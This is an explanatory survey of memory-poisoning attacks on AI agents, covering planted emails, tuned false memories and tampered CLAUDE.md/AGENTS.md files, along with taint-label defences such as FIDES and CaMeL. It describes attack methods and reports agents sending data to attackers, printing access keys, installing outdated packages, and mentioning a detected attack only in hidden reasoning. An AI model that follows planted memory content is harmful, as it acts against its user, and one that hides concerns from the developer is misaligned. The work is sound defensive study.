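# Persistent memory in AI agents: carrying untrusted content and rule-relevant history between sessions

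## Agents, memory and rules that depend on what happened before

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, edit a file or make a payment. Many agents keep notes between sessions, so what an agent reads on Monday can affect what it does on Friday. Many safety rules for agents also depend on what happened earlier. A typical rule lets an agent send messages without the user's approval only until it has read something a stranger could have written.

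A problem arises when an agent's notes cover earlier events than a rule does. Suppose a rule covers only the current run, and the agent begins that run by reading its own note about last week's email. How much the rule protects an agent with a memory depends on whether reading the note should count as reading the email.

### Agents and sessions

At each turn of the loop, the program gives the model the conversation so far. The model either writes a reply or requests a tool call and chooses its arguments. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) stress in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the model only requests the call, and the surrounding program decides whether to execute it. A policy engine, meaning code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call, fits naturally between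 the request and its execution.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, treats the model itself as an untrusted component. The model's good behaviour may help, but no guarantee should depend on it. On this view, the system should control updates to persistent state as well as file access, commands and network traffic, so a policy engine can stop an agent from saving a note.

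A session is one run of an agent with its own context, the text that the model receives as input. When the session ends, the context is lost and only what the agent stored remains. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) discusses erasing the context as a security measure, using the example of a user who gives a second task to a browser agent that already has untrusted data in its context. According to the paper, this reset is secure but can make the agent less useful, because it loses its context. That seems right for an agent without memory, but if the agent saves a note before the reset and loads it afterwards, part of the old context survives.

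### Four forms of persistent memory

Persistent memory is anything an agent stores in one session and can load in a later one. A memory entry, such as a line in a list or a single extracted fact, is the smallest stored unit that the agent can read back and that can carry its own tag. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on four kinds of memory in the same email assistant, and these four cover the common forms.

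| Form | When the agent writes it | When the agent reads it | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file or list | When the model calls a memory tool, usually because the user said "remember" or "save" | At every turn, in full, inside the system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of the conversation) | Yes, as plain text |
| Extracted facts | After each turn, when a second model condenses the exchange into short facts | At every turn, the ten facts that best match the user's message | Not in practice: the facts sit in a vector database, an index that finds text by similarity of meaning |
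| Indexed conversation chunks | As conversations accumulate, in pieces of 512 characters | At every turn, the eight best-matching pieces | Not in practice, for the same reason |
| Carried-over conversation | Continuously, since the transcript is the memory | Always, until the oldest text drops out of a full context | As far as the product displays old transcripts |

Unlike the other forms, extracted facts are no longer in anyone's original words. Das and colleagues used Mem0, an open-source framework that compares each new fact with the old ones to remove duplicates and resolve contradictions. An entry in such a store may have several sources, or a source that no longer exists. This kind of rewriting, in which a model turns raw records into shorter memory entries, is called consolidation.

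An agent can save content to memory without the user asking it to. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts memory writes by what triggers them. The trigger may be an explicit instruction to save something, or a standing line in the system prompt telling the agent to keep whatever seems relevant. Agents also summarise what has happened when the context is full or the session ends, and some turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The model decides what to store in every case except the explicit instruction, which can come from a web page as easily as from the user.

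Dash and colleagues also report that current systems have no robust way of tracking where an entry came from. That is slightly too sweeping, since Mem0 keeps a history of edits to its facts. But this history falls well short of a provenance tag, which is stored with the entry and records where it came from and what the agent derived it from.

### Prompt injection

Untrusted content is text or data that someone other than the user or operator could have written, such as web pages, emails and many tool results. Prompt injection is text planted in such content that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It works because instructions and data reach the model in a single stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably separates them. For example, an agent that opens an email only to summarise it may forward the user's private mail if the email contains an instruction to do so.

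A planted instruction can also be stored in memory and take effect weeks later. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in a shipped product, the ChatGPT app for macOS, where an injection into the app's "Memories" sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server.

Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that an attacker may not need an instruction. Their example is an invoice that contains the attacker's bank account number. The agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still send the money to the attacker, because the harm lies in a value passed to the payment tool. A filter that looks for text resembling commands would not flag the account number.

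### Trust labels and secrecy labels

Information-flow control, a branch of computer security decades older than language models, tracks where data came from and controls where it may go. It attaches a label to every piece of data and computes a new label whenever a program combines data.

A trust label (the technical literature says "integrity") records whether an outsider could have written the data. In the simplest version there are two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and a combination takes the worse of the two. With ⊔ as the sign for combining labels:

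T ⊔ T = T, while T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U.

A secrecy label ("confidentiality") records who may read the data. It can be simply public or secret, or it can list the permitted readers. When data with two such lists is combined, only people on both lists may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. Trust labels can also list people, in this case the possible writers, and the combined data keeps everyone on either list. If the same groups were the possible writers of the two files, any of the four people could have contributed to the summary.

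The same arithmetic applies to an agent's whole context. If the messages in it have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the context has the label

ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ,

and one untrusted message is enough to make the result untrusted. In computer security this is the low-water-mark rule. A reader's trust falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read, and reading trusted material afterwards does not raise it again. The stricter alternative, from Kenneth Biba's work on integrity in the 1970s, is to forbid a trusted program to read untrusted data in the first place, which would leave an email assistant with very little to do. Under the low-water-mark rule the agent may read the email, but the session then carries a taint, a mark that it has been exposed to untrusted content. A memory entry can carry a taint in the same way.

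This approach is coarse, since a summary of ten emails, nine from close colleagues and one from a stranger, is labelled untrusted as a whole. Costa and colleagues give every model response the label of the entire context behind it because nobody can trace precisely how a label should pass through a language model. They mention finer methods, which try to find the messages that influenced a response and then regenerate it from those messages alone, but leave them out of their system for simplicity.

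An untrusted entry or value can become trusted only through an endorsement, which is a deliberate, recorded act that raises its trust level. For example, a user endorses an account number by comparing it with the signed contract and then confirming it.

### A rule about the past, and an invoice

A rule is history-dependent if whether it permits an action depends on earlier events. One example is *after reading untrusted content, no payment or outside message without the user's confirmation*. Under this rule, a payment can go through without confirmation at nine o'clock, but an identical payment at ten needs confirmation if the agent opened a stranger's email in between.

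Write H for the events that the rule takes into account. The policy engine allows a payment or outside message *a* if

- H contains no untrusted read, or
- the user has confirmed *a*.

The rule doesn't specify where its history window, H, begins. In practice, H tends to begin with the session, because a new context starts with a new label and log. This causes no difficulty within a single session.

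The following case tests this. It adds a middle step to a two-day example from Girrens and Wang, in which an agent retrieves an Acme invoice on Monday and the user asks it on Tuesday to pay the invoice they discussed.

On Monday the user asks the agent to look up the invoice from Acme, a supplier, and keep the details. The agent opens an email that an attacker wrote, containing an invoice that looks ordinary but lists the attacker's account number. The agent saves a note with the supplier, amount and account number. Reading the email has made the session untrusted, so if the user had asked the agent to pay the invoice in that session, the rule would have required a confirmation.

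On Wednesday the agent rewrites the week's notes in its memory as a weekly summary. The summary has one line about Acme, giving the amount due and the account to pay. The agent opens no email while doing this.

On Friday the user starts a new session and says "pay Acme". The agent loads the summary, finds the account number and requests the payment. The session log contains the user's request, a read of the agent's own summary and a payment call, but no untrusted read, so the policy engine allows the payment without human approval.

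Every component worked as its builder intended. The account number kept its full effect from Monday to Friday, but the information that a stranger had supplied it was lost, and this kind of change is called laundering. A session's effective history consists of its own events and the events that led to each memory entry it has read. If H had been this history, it would have included Monday's email on Friday, and the rule would have given a different verdict.

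### How FIDES and CaMeL enforce such rules within one run

Much of the later work uses two designs from 2025 as reference points. One is FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. It keeps labels on messages, tool calls, arguments and results, and its policy engine checks a rule against those labels before each tool call. The rule closest to the one above covers consequential actions and allows a call only if the combined label of the call and all its arguments is trusted. Otherwise, the engine refuses the call without a confirmation step and reports the refusal to the model, which can then try something else.

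For trust, the context label is a one-bit history that records whether the agent has read untrusted content earlier in the run. Costa and colleagues note that the loop could also keep the full labelled conversation and the list of past actions, and check any condition on them. A limit of one payment per day would be such a rule.

FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent loop. With the checks on, the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal) was zero, after excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged. But the checks also cut the share of banking tasks that the ordinary loop completed from 98.8 to 37.5 percent, even with no attack under way. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file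 and act on it, and reading the file is enough to block the transaction. This is over-tainting, which means marking so much as untrusted that legitimate work stops. GPT-4o is an old model and a newer one would do better on many of the tasks, but the checks would still block its transactions in any context that the rule counts as untrusted.

FIDES reduces the damage by keeping untrusted data out of the context. When a tool returns something with a worse label than the context has, the program stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name as an argument without reading the contents. If it needs to know something about them, a second model with no tools reads the variable and returns an answer, in a fixed format if necessary. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a policy may accept that much influence from an untrusted source. With these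 methods, the agent completed 52.5 percent of banking tasks under the checks, compared with 37.5 percent for the ordinary loop, but this was still well below the rate without the checks.

For Monday's invoice, the variable keeps the context trusted, so no text in the email can talk the model into an extra transfer, but the account number inside the variable is still untrusted. The payment will go through if the policy requires only that the model chose the *tool* on trusted grounds, but not if it also requires trusted *arguments*. Costa and colleagues describe both policies and suggest a mixed rule for messages, under which the recipient must be trusted but the body need not be. A payee's account is surely more like a recipient than a body. They say, however, that the policies in their AgentDojo tests did not check tool arguments, so the zero above is weak evidence about planted account numbers.

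CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. A privileged model translates the user's request into a program. A quarantined model, which cannot change the program, reads the emails and web pages and returns values. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) explains that the program is written in a restricted subset of Python and that a custom interpreter tracks taint on every value as the program runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) represents the taint tag on each value as a pair, the set of sources that tainted the value and the set of readers who may see it. Each tool has its own policy over these tags.

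If the user had asked on Monday to pay the invoice, the program would have found the email, had the quarantined model extract the amount and the account, and called the payment tool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which formalises the two-model pattern behind CaMeL, states that an injection here cannot add a call but can make the quarantined model's answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation in a program that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss, since text planted in the calendar can still alter the email's contents.

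So the payment tool's policy has to check where the account number came from. It can then refuse the call or ask the user; *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists user confirmation among CaMeL's mechanisms. Girrens and Wang see a weakness in the guarantee's dependence on someone having written each tool's policy correctly and completely. A payment policy that checks the amount but not the account would allow the invoice to be paid. FIDES applies one general comparison of labels, which leaves less room for such mistakes but makes cruder distinctions.

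### What the two designs assume about stored state

On Friday, everything turns on the label with which the weekly summary enters the session.

In the formal model of FIDES, tools read from and write to a datastore in which every variable has a label. When a tool writes a variable, the variable gets the combined label of the call, the arguments and whatever else the tool read. In the week's example, Monday's note is untrusted. Wednesday's session becomes untrusted by reading the note, so the summary it writes is also untrusted, and on Friday the engine correctly stops the payment.

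But that requires somebody to keep the labels between sessions. Costa and colleagues' loop starts from a labelled datastore and ends by returning a labelled reply, and whoever builds the system is responsible for passing the updated labels to the next run. Costa and colleagues assume that data come with labels or that the system can infer them. In their experiments, code wrapped around the tools assigned labels when data were read. As Girrens and Wang point out, AgentDojo's tasks reset the agent's state, so no task needed a label stored in an earlier session.

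Ouyang and Hou (2026), who propose a rival design in *MemLineage*, are more critical of FIDES. They say it enforces labels while the agent plans but does not preserve them when a model derives a new memory entry from old ones. This criticism seems accurate for what Costa and colleagues tested. It seems too harsh for their formal model, in which a language model's response inherits the label of its context and the rule for writing passes that label on.

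The form of memory also affects how its contents are labelled. FIDES labels system and user messages as trusted by default, but permits other labels. A notes list like the one Das and colleagues describe sits inside the system prompt, so if the builder keeps the default, Friday's summary arrives as trusted text and the payment goes through. If a memory tool fetched the same summary, it could arrive with its proper label.

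CaMeL has a similar weakness. Its protection of the plan assumes that the privileged model reads only the user's request, and that the request is trustworthy. If the weekly summary is in that model's prompt, Monday's email can indirectly influence the program itself. If the program fetches the summary through a tool instead, the account number is labelled with whatever source the tool declares. A tool that declares "the agent's own notes" would satisfy a payment policy written with emails in mind. Jiang and colleagues draw a similar boundary, classing both systems as defences for agent execution and treating the writing, recall and reuse of memory as a separate problem.

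## How planted content survives into later sessions

The attacker in the invoice example sent one email on Monday and did nothing after that. For the payment to go through on Friday, the agent had to open the email, save the account number, still have it four days later and then use it. Every attack through memory has to complete these four stages. Measured success rates range from zero to 100 percent, partly because researchers count success at different stages.

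### The four stages

An attacker who cannot access the memory directly has to leave text where the agent will read it, for example in an email or on a web page. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the email assistant and the four kinds of memory described above. Its attacker can choose only the sender name, subject and body of a message, cannot see whether the agent opened the email or saved anything from it, and learns of a success only when stolen data arrives. The experiments below all ensure that the agent reads the planted text, or start with the text already in memory, so their success rates leave out the chance that the agent never comes across it.

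The planted text then has to become a memory entry. This happens automatically in systems that index conversations. It is harder in systems that keep a list of notes, because the model saves only the text it selects. In systems that store extracted facts, the facts have to keep enough of the text's meaning for the attack to work later.

The entry then has to lie dormant in memory until it is useful to the attacker. Before then, the agent may delete it, replace it with a contradicting fact, or lose it when a full context drops its oldest text.

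At the last stage, the memory system has to load the entry in a session where it can do harm, and the model has to act on it. An instruction to forward tax details has no effect in a conversation about holiday plans, or if the agent can't send messages.

If dormancy counts as part of retrieval, the chance of a complete attack is

P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(acted on, given retrieved).

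*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026, in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML) measured separately how often a false memory was stored, retrieved and acted on for six models. In tests of attacks aimed at a later tool action, DeepSeek V4-Pro stored the false memory 88.5 percent of the time. A separate model that selects memories retrieved it for 95 percent of related requests, and DeepSeek acted on it in 80 percent of the sessions where it was in context. Multiplying the three rates gives about 67 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had retrieval and action rates that were not much better, at 94 and 60 percent, but it stored the memory in only 6.5 percent of tests, so its product is below 4 percent. The paper's own end-to-end figures for related requests range from 3 to 66 percent across the six models.

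### Who plants the entry

AgentPoison (2024), by Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, assumes that the attacker can write entries directly into the agent's memory or document store, where they stay unused until a request contains a trigger phrase. According to Piet and colleagues, the attack worked more than 80 percent of the time with fewer than one entry in a thousand poisoned. In MINJA (2025), by Shen Dong and colleagues, the attacker is a user of the agent with no write access, who only asks questions chosen so that the agent's own answers become misleading records that it retrieves later. This is a serious problem for an agent whose users share a memory, but hardly for a personal assistant with one user.

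Most later work concerns an attacker who controls only content that the agent reads. MemoryGraft, an attack Srivastava and He described in 2025, plants records of supposedly successful tasks in the agent's memory. The agent then copies the recorded procedure when a similar task comes up.

An attacker could plausibly gain direct write access to a coding agent's memory. Anthropic's Claude Code loads a project file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and OpenAI's Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. These files often sit in a shared code repository. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) point out in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* that anyone who can change the file, for instance through an accepted pull request (a proposed change that a project member approves), can steer the agent without touching the developer's prompt. Developers also copy these files from public repositories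 and online forums, as Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) note in *Bad Memory*, and so adopt every instruction in them.

### Getting the agent to save it

Pulipaka and colleagues assembled 700 pairs, each combining an ordinary document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of source code, with a false memory about the user. They searched for a single wording that would work in any document. One model proposed wordings, the researchers tested each on a batch of documents, and a second model reviewed the failures and suggested reasons for them. For comparison, they also ran an older attack that hides the false memory in a fake user review.

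When the attacker tried to plant a false preference or belief, GPT-5.5 stored it in 4.2 percent of tests with the fake review and in 99.8 percent with the tuned wording. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from zero to 64.2 percent. A low success rate for a fixed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from an attacker who can keep trying.

The software around the model also matters. When a separate Mem0-style memory manager did the saving, the tuned wording worked in 75 percent of tests on GPT-5.5 and 13.6 percent on Sonnet. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. Sonnet stayed fairly resistant to the tool-action attacks even in more permissive set-ups, which the researchers take as a sign that its safety training helps.

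Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 test cases, running both on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Planted content reached the memory in 34 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 67 percent on Hermes, which saves more freely and condenses its memory sooner. The gap was widest for false statements that look like facts worth keeping and contain no instruction. OpenClaw saved 8 percent of these and Hermes saved 65 percent. The Acme invoice is closest to this kind of attack, because the planted item was just an account number.

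In their tests with email, Slack and web pages, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the planted text in a block labelled as external data and told it to treat the text as untrusted. The write rates are more worrying in that the model had been warned. But supplying the text this way makes the tests less like real use, in which the agent fetches the text through a tool.

Gadgil and colleagues, by contrast, rarely succeeded when they used outside content to try to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files. This is more surprising because the test workspace contained a standing instruction to save anything useful without asking. But the attempts were preliminary, and Gadgil and colleagues give no counts and did not run an automated search for better wordings. They suggest that the agents treat memory files as more privileged than other files, which may be right. A web page's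 claims also fit less naturally in a file of standing instructions than in a list of user preferences, and Pulipaka and colleagues' hand-written attacks also did badly against GPT-5.5 and Sonnet. The two sets of results are compatible, but nobody has yet run the tuned attack on the coding agents' files.

### Lying dormant

Trojan Hippo is the best-known test of how long a planted entry lasts. The attacker's email contains an instruction to wait until the user raises a sensitive topic (finance, health, law, tax or identity) and then send the attacker what the user wrote. Piet and colleagues tuned the email separately for each combination of topic and kind of memory. A model proposed variants, the researchers' program ran the agent on each one, and another model scored the outcome and suggested improvements. For each combination, the researchers tuned on one test case and measured success on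 four new ones, so the five topics give twenty test cases for each kind of memory.

The agent read the email once. It then went through up to 100 harmless sessions before the user mentioned the topic. With no defences in place, these were the success rates after 100 sessions:

| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, using emails tuned against GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
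| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Indexed conversation | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Carried-over conversation | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Piet and colleagues summarise the attack's success rate as up to 85–100 percent. The highest rate was 85 percent for GPT-5-mini and 100 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it was far lower for GPT-5-mini with a notes list.

On Gemini, the success rate showed no steady decline between zero and 100 harmless sessions, but it varied widely from run to run. Across twenty random orderings of the 100 sessions, the standard deviation was 43 percentage points for indexed conversations and 33 for carried-over ones. With carried-over conversations, the success rate was 100 percent in 14 of the 20 orderings and much lower in the other six. The figures in the table therefore average very different outcomes, and what else is in the memory seems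 to matter more than how long the entry has been there.

The weaker results on GPT-5 come from a weaker test, since nobody tuned the emails against it. Piet and colleagues expect tuning would raise the rates considerably, but did not try it because of the cost. Their expectation is reasonable given how much tuning achieved against other models.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through five open-source memory systems. They joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of up to 60 task sessions, with one shared memory per sequence, and added an attacker's instruction to a single tool result. They then checked every later session for the instruction and its effects. The main runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The first four columns below cover tuned text and tasks from a single field, such as banking. The last column covers mixed tasks, with a memory that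 already held about 50 harmless conversations.

| Memory system | Saved | Retrieved, share of later sessions | Acted on, share of later tasks | Sequences with at least one later success | The same, with a full memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% | 0% |
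| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora (facts linked to past episodes) | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% | 45% |

Four of the five systems saved the planted text almost every time, so the differences between them arise mostly after the text is saved. Graphiti stores full records of what happened but returns short facts derived from them. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the record contained the planted text word for word, but the returned facts omitted it. Letta includes a core section of its memory in every session's context. Planted text that got into this section kept working for as long as the researchers measured, but it rarely got in when the memory was full.

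These results seem to contradict Trojan Hippo, where 100 harmless sessions made little difference. Two differences between the tests probably explain this. Piet and colleagues ended each run with a request on the topic they had tuned the email for, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many unrelated to the planted instruction. The harmless sessions also came after the planting in Trojan Hippo but before it in the full-memory test, where the new text had to compete with many existing memories.

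Planted text can spread to new memory entries. When an agent retrieves the text and acts on it, the session's record is saved to memory with the text included. In MemoryDojo, with tuned text, 37 to 63 percent of sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved a later copy or rewritten version, usually together with the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same message make an instruction look like an established practice.

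Ordinary files can carry planted content too. In one of Gadgil and colleagues' tests, a memory file contained a rule that every new program must include code to print the user's private access key. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the rule in 60 percent of first sessions and in all second sessions. By then the project contained a program with that code, and Haiku more readily added it to another. In a different test, GPT-5.2 moved a planted instruction from a minor notes file into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed the rule about the access key, but it left the rule in the file in all ten trials, so a weaker model could still read it in a later session.

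### Coming back and taking effect

Pulipaka and colleagues found that the separate memory model retrieved a false memory in 90 to 98 percent of cases when the user's new request was related to it, and in 3 to 18 percent when the request was unrelated. An attacker can exploit this by guessing what the user will ask and wording the memory to resemble it. Relevance makes no difference when the agent loads its memory in full, as with a notes list or CLAUDE.md.

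Once the entry is in context, the agent may be more likely to follow it than the original email. Developers train models to follow the system prompt and to treat instructions in tool results with caution. Many agents put retrieved memories in the system prompt, so, as Piet and colleagues argue, training that was meant to protect against planted instructions makes the model more likely to follow them.

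Models often retrieve planted text without acting on it. In MemoryDojo, when the text was untuned, about a quarter of retrievals led to the attacker's action on four of the memory systems, and about one in seven did on Mem0. Tuning the text raised the share for Letta from 24 to 64 percent, although Letta retrieved the text only slightly more often.

Gadgil and colleagues tested which kinds of planted instruction models follow, placing each one directly in a memory file and running ten trials per model. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed the rule about printing the access key. But Opus installed an outdated software package with known security flaws in 90 percent of trials, and GPT-5.5 did so in 80 percent, because the request looked like routine project set-up. GPT-5.5 always followed a rule to recommend a particular credit card, while Opus never did. Each instruction was in a different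 file, so the comparison is rough, but capable models do seem to spot obvious theft more easily than an outdated package version.

Encountering an obvious attack can make an agent more likely to resist a subtle one in a later session. Opus installed the package in 70 percent of trials, and GPT-5.5 in 50 percent, when the instruction to install it was the first planted instruction they encountered. Neither model installed it when they had encountered the access-key rule in an earlier session.

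Coding agents can notice an attack and still fail to resist it. Santos de Moura and Güler gave agents 36 programming tasks, along with project files that discouraged security checks. Some files presented removing the checks as good engineering, and others explicitly demanded it. Some agents flagged the file as an attack but still produced vulnerable code. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning trace, which the developer was unlikely to read.

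An attack can also be spread over several entries that are harmless one by one. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, give an example in which an attacker mentions on separate occasions that there are two places to deploy software, that the new one is faster, and what its address is. Only when the agent retrieves all three does it send the software to the attacker. To detect such combinations, Gao and colleagues remove entries and see how far the agent's answer changes. Write Δᵢ for the change after removing entry i, and Δᵢⱼ for the change after removing i and j together. The interaction between the two is

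Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ.

Suppose a change from the attacker's answer to the correct one counts as 1. If the attack needs both entries, removing either or both stops it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only entry i matters, Ω = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A check that looks at each entry as the agent saves it cannot measure Ω, and Gao and colleagues report that such checks do much worse against combined and delayed attacks than against single false entries.

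### Why the success rates differ

The main figures from these studies look comparable, but they measure different things.

| Study | Where the planted text starts | Main figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | An email tuned to the memory type | 85% and 100% | Private data sent to the attacker, for each model's most vulnerable memory type |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document with tuned wording | 60–89% | Harmful actions, given that the entry is in context and the request is related |
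| Dash and colleagues | Outside content, with six types of attack | 50.46% | Planted entries saved to memory |
| Gao and colleagues | User messages, tool results or messages from other agents | 55–67% | Answers that match the attacker's target |
| Yang and colleagues | One tool result with tuned text | 30–71% | Task sequences with at least one later success |
| Gadgil and colleagues | The memory file itself | 23–63% | Attacker's actions in a single session, averaged over three goals |

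The 50.46 percent "attack success rate" from Dash and colleagues is the figure most likely to mislead, because it covers only the writing stage and averages two very different agents. In their separate results for later sessions, a saved entry affected a later session 17 percent of the time on OpenClaw and 65 percent on Hermes. Multiplying the writing and later-session rates for each type of attack, then averaging, gives complete attacks in roughly 5 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 43 percent on Hermes. Much of the gap in later-session rates comes from how the agents load memory. Hermes puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads memory only when the model calls a search tool.

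The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* on the ICML site applies the 60–89 percent figure to successful injections, while the full paper's abstract applies it to successful retrievals. The full paper's results support applying it to retrievals, but only for requests related to the false memory.

Gao and colleagues tested ten models on 1,227 cases and found an unusually narrow range of attack success rates, from 55 percent for GPT-4o to 67 percent for GPT-5. Their attacker can sometimes type directly to the agent, as in MINJA, so these rates don't only measure attacks through outside content. Many of the cases also rely on a false fact or preference, which a model has little reason to doubt once it is in memory. That might be why the more capable models did no better.

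### Attacks on shipped products

Security researcher Johann Rehberger developed the ChatGPT attack mentioned earlier and named it SpAIware. In 2025 he also planted false entries in Google Gemini's long-term memory. The same year, Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a malicious web page could leave lasting instructions in an agent built on Amazon Bedrock by getting them into the summary the agent stores when a session ends.

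Piet and colleagues describe most demonstrations of this kind as proofs of concept that surfaced briefly before the vendors patched them. In a case involving Claude Code, researchers at Cisco used a malicious software package to change the agent's global memory file and a setting that runs with every user prompt. The changes survived restarts and applied to all projects. Gadgil and colleagues report that Anthropic closed that route in version 2.1.50, but the project files they studied are meant to be editable, so a patch can't simply lock them.

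Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so these results show that the problem exists in the products but not how common it is.

Real attackers have started to use memory too. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on what they call AI recommendation poisoning, in which someone plants memories for profit to influence an assistant's later recommendations. Snyk, a security company, documented a campaign on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, in which malicious add-ons altered agents' memory and personality files to persist. These attackers did not need to persuade a model to save anything, because the user had installed the add-on that changed the files.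 An agent's resistance to saving planted text, which most of the experiments measure, does not protect against this kind of attack.

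## Does reading a note count as reading its source?

On Friday, the agent in the invoice example reads only its own weekly summary, so a rule about untrusted reads isn't triggered. Whether this is a flaw in the rule depends on what the rule is for.

### The argument for yes

The case for treating the summary as a read of Monday's email has four premises.

1. The rule restricts an agent that has read untrusted content because such content can steer the model or supply it with harmful values.
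2. That power can survive storage and rewriting.
3. When the agent reads the entry in a later session, whatever survived is in front of the model again.
4. A rule should apply wherever the reason for it applies, unless applying it there costs too much.

The first three premises imply that the reason for the rule holds on Friday as well as on Monday. With the fourth, they also imply that the history window H should be the session's effective history, which includes the email. The most serious objection is to the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook.

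The rule covers every untrusted read because the policy engine can't distinguish harmless content from harmful content. It would have applied on Monday even to an email that said only that Acme's office closes at five. Premise 1 seems to fail when a note holds only that fact, but an engine that could recognize the note as harmless could also exempt the email. The objection is therefore to the rule in general and gives no special reason to exempt notes. Whether a fact is harmless also depends on what the agent later does with it, since an account number that does no damage in a budget report could do damage elsewhere.

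One objection to premise 2 is that rewriting filters out the harm, and some evidence supports it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that stored raw text with agents whose memories had been rewritten by Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from 2024. Rewriting cut the attack success rate from 100 to 49 percent in scenarios based on AgentDojo, but the rate fell only to 93 percent in synthetic scenarios. When the prompt did not ask for sources, 96 to 100 percent of the rewritten AgentDojo memories, depending on the model, presented outside content as the user's own history or usual way of working, which disguises the attacks that remain.

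Filtering is also more likely to remove a planted command than a harmful value. A good summary of an invoice keeps the account number, since the note would be useless without it, so better summaries might make the invoice attack more reliable.

Premise 3 is true of the four forms of memory described earlier, but not of every design. In PerMIT, a system proposed by Jiang and colleagues, a request for an untrusted entry returns only a handle, which is a name that the model can pass to a tool without seeing what it stands for. An agent that holds only the handle has not read the note's text, so the text cannot steer it. But if the handle stands for the attacker's account number, a payment made with it would still go to the attacker, so PerMIT requires a confirmation whenever the model passes a handle to a tool.

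The user may also have checked the note between sessions, which is a good reason to treat the entry differently, but only for the parts they checked. A user who reads the weekly summary to see how much Acme is owed has not verified the account number. Jiang and colleagues tie each approval to an exact value and a named tool. An approval creates a new trusted copy of the value and leaves the original entry untrusted. They note that "trusted" here means authorised, so a trusted value can still be wrong. A check therefore supports a recorded endorsement of what the user checked, but not a general exemption for notes the user could have looked at.

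The objection to premise 4 is that the rule would taint so much that it would no longer protect the user. If an agent reads email every day and loads its whole notes list at the start of each session, one tainted line in the notes taints every later session and everything the agent writes in it. Before long, the rule no longer distinguishes risky payments from ordinary ones, so the user has to confirm every payment and will probably stop reading the confirmations.

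Finer labels partly answer this. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposal for an agent operating system, describes a session with a trusted public preference, a trusted secret email and an untrusted public web excerpt. A combined label for all three would be untrusted and secret, which would make most of the memory unusable. *AgentKernel* therefore labels each item separately, so the preference stays trusted and public. This helps a memory system that loads a few relevant entries at a time, but much less once a model has read all three items and written something new, because any of them could have shaped the result.

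Another reply is that over-tainting comes from the restrictions applied after a tainted read. If a rule requires too many confirmations, its designers can limit it to fewer actions. The inconvenience of the confirmations doesn't show that the note was free of the email's influence. So the argument seems sound as a default for any entry that the model itself reads and that nobody has endorsed, though which actions to restrict remains open.

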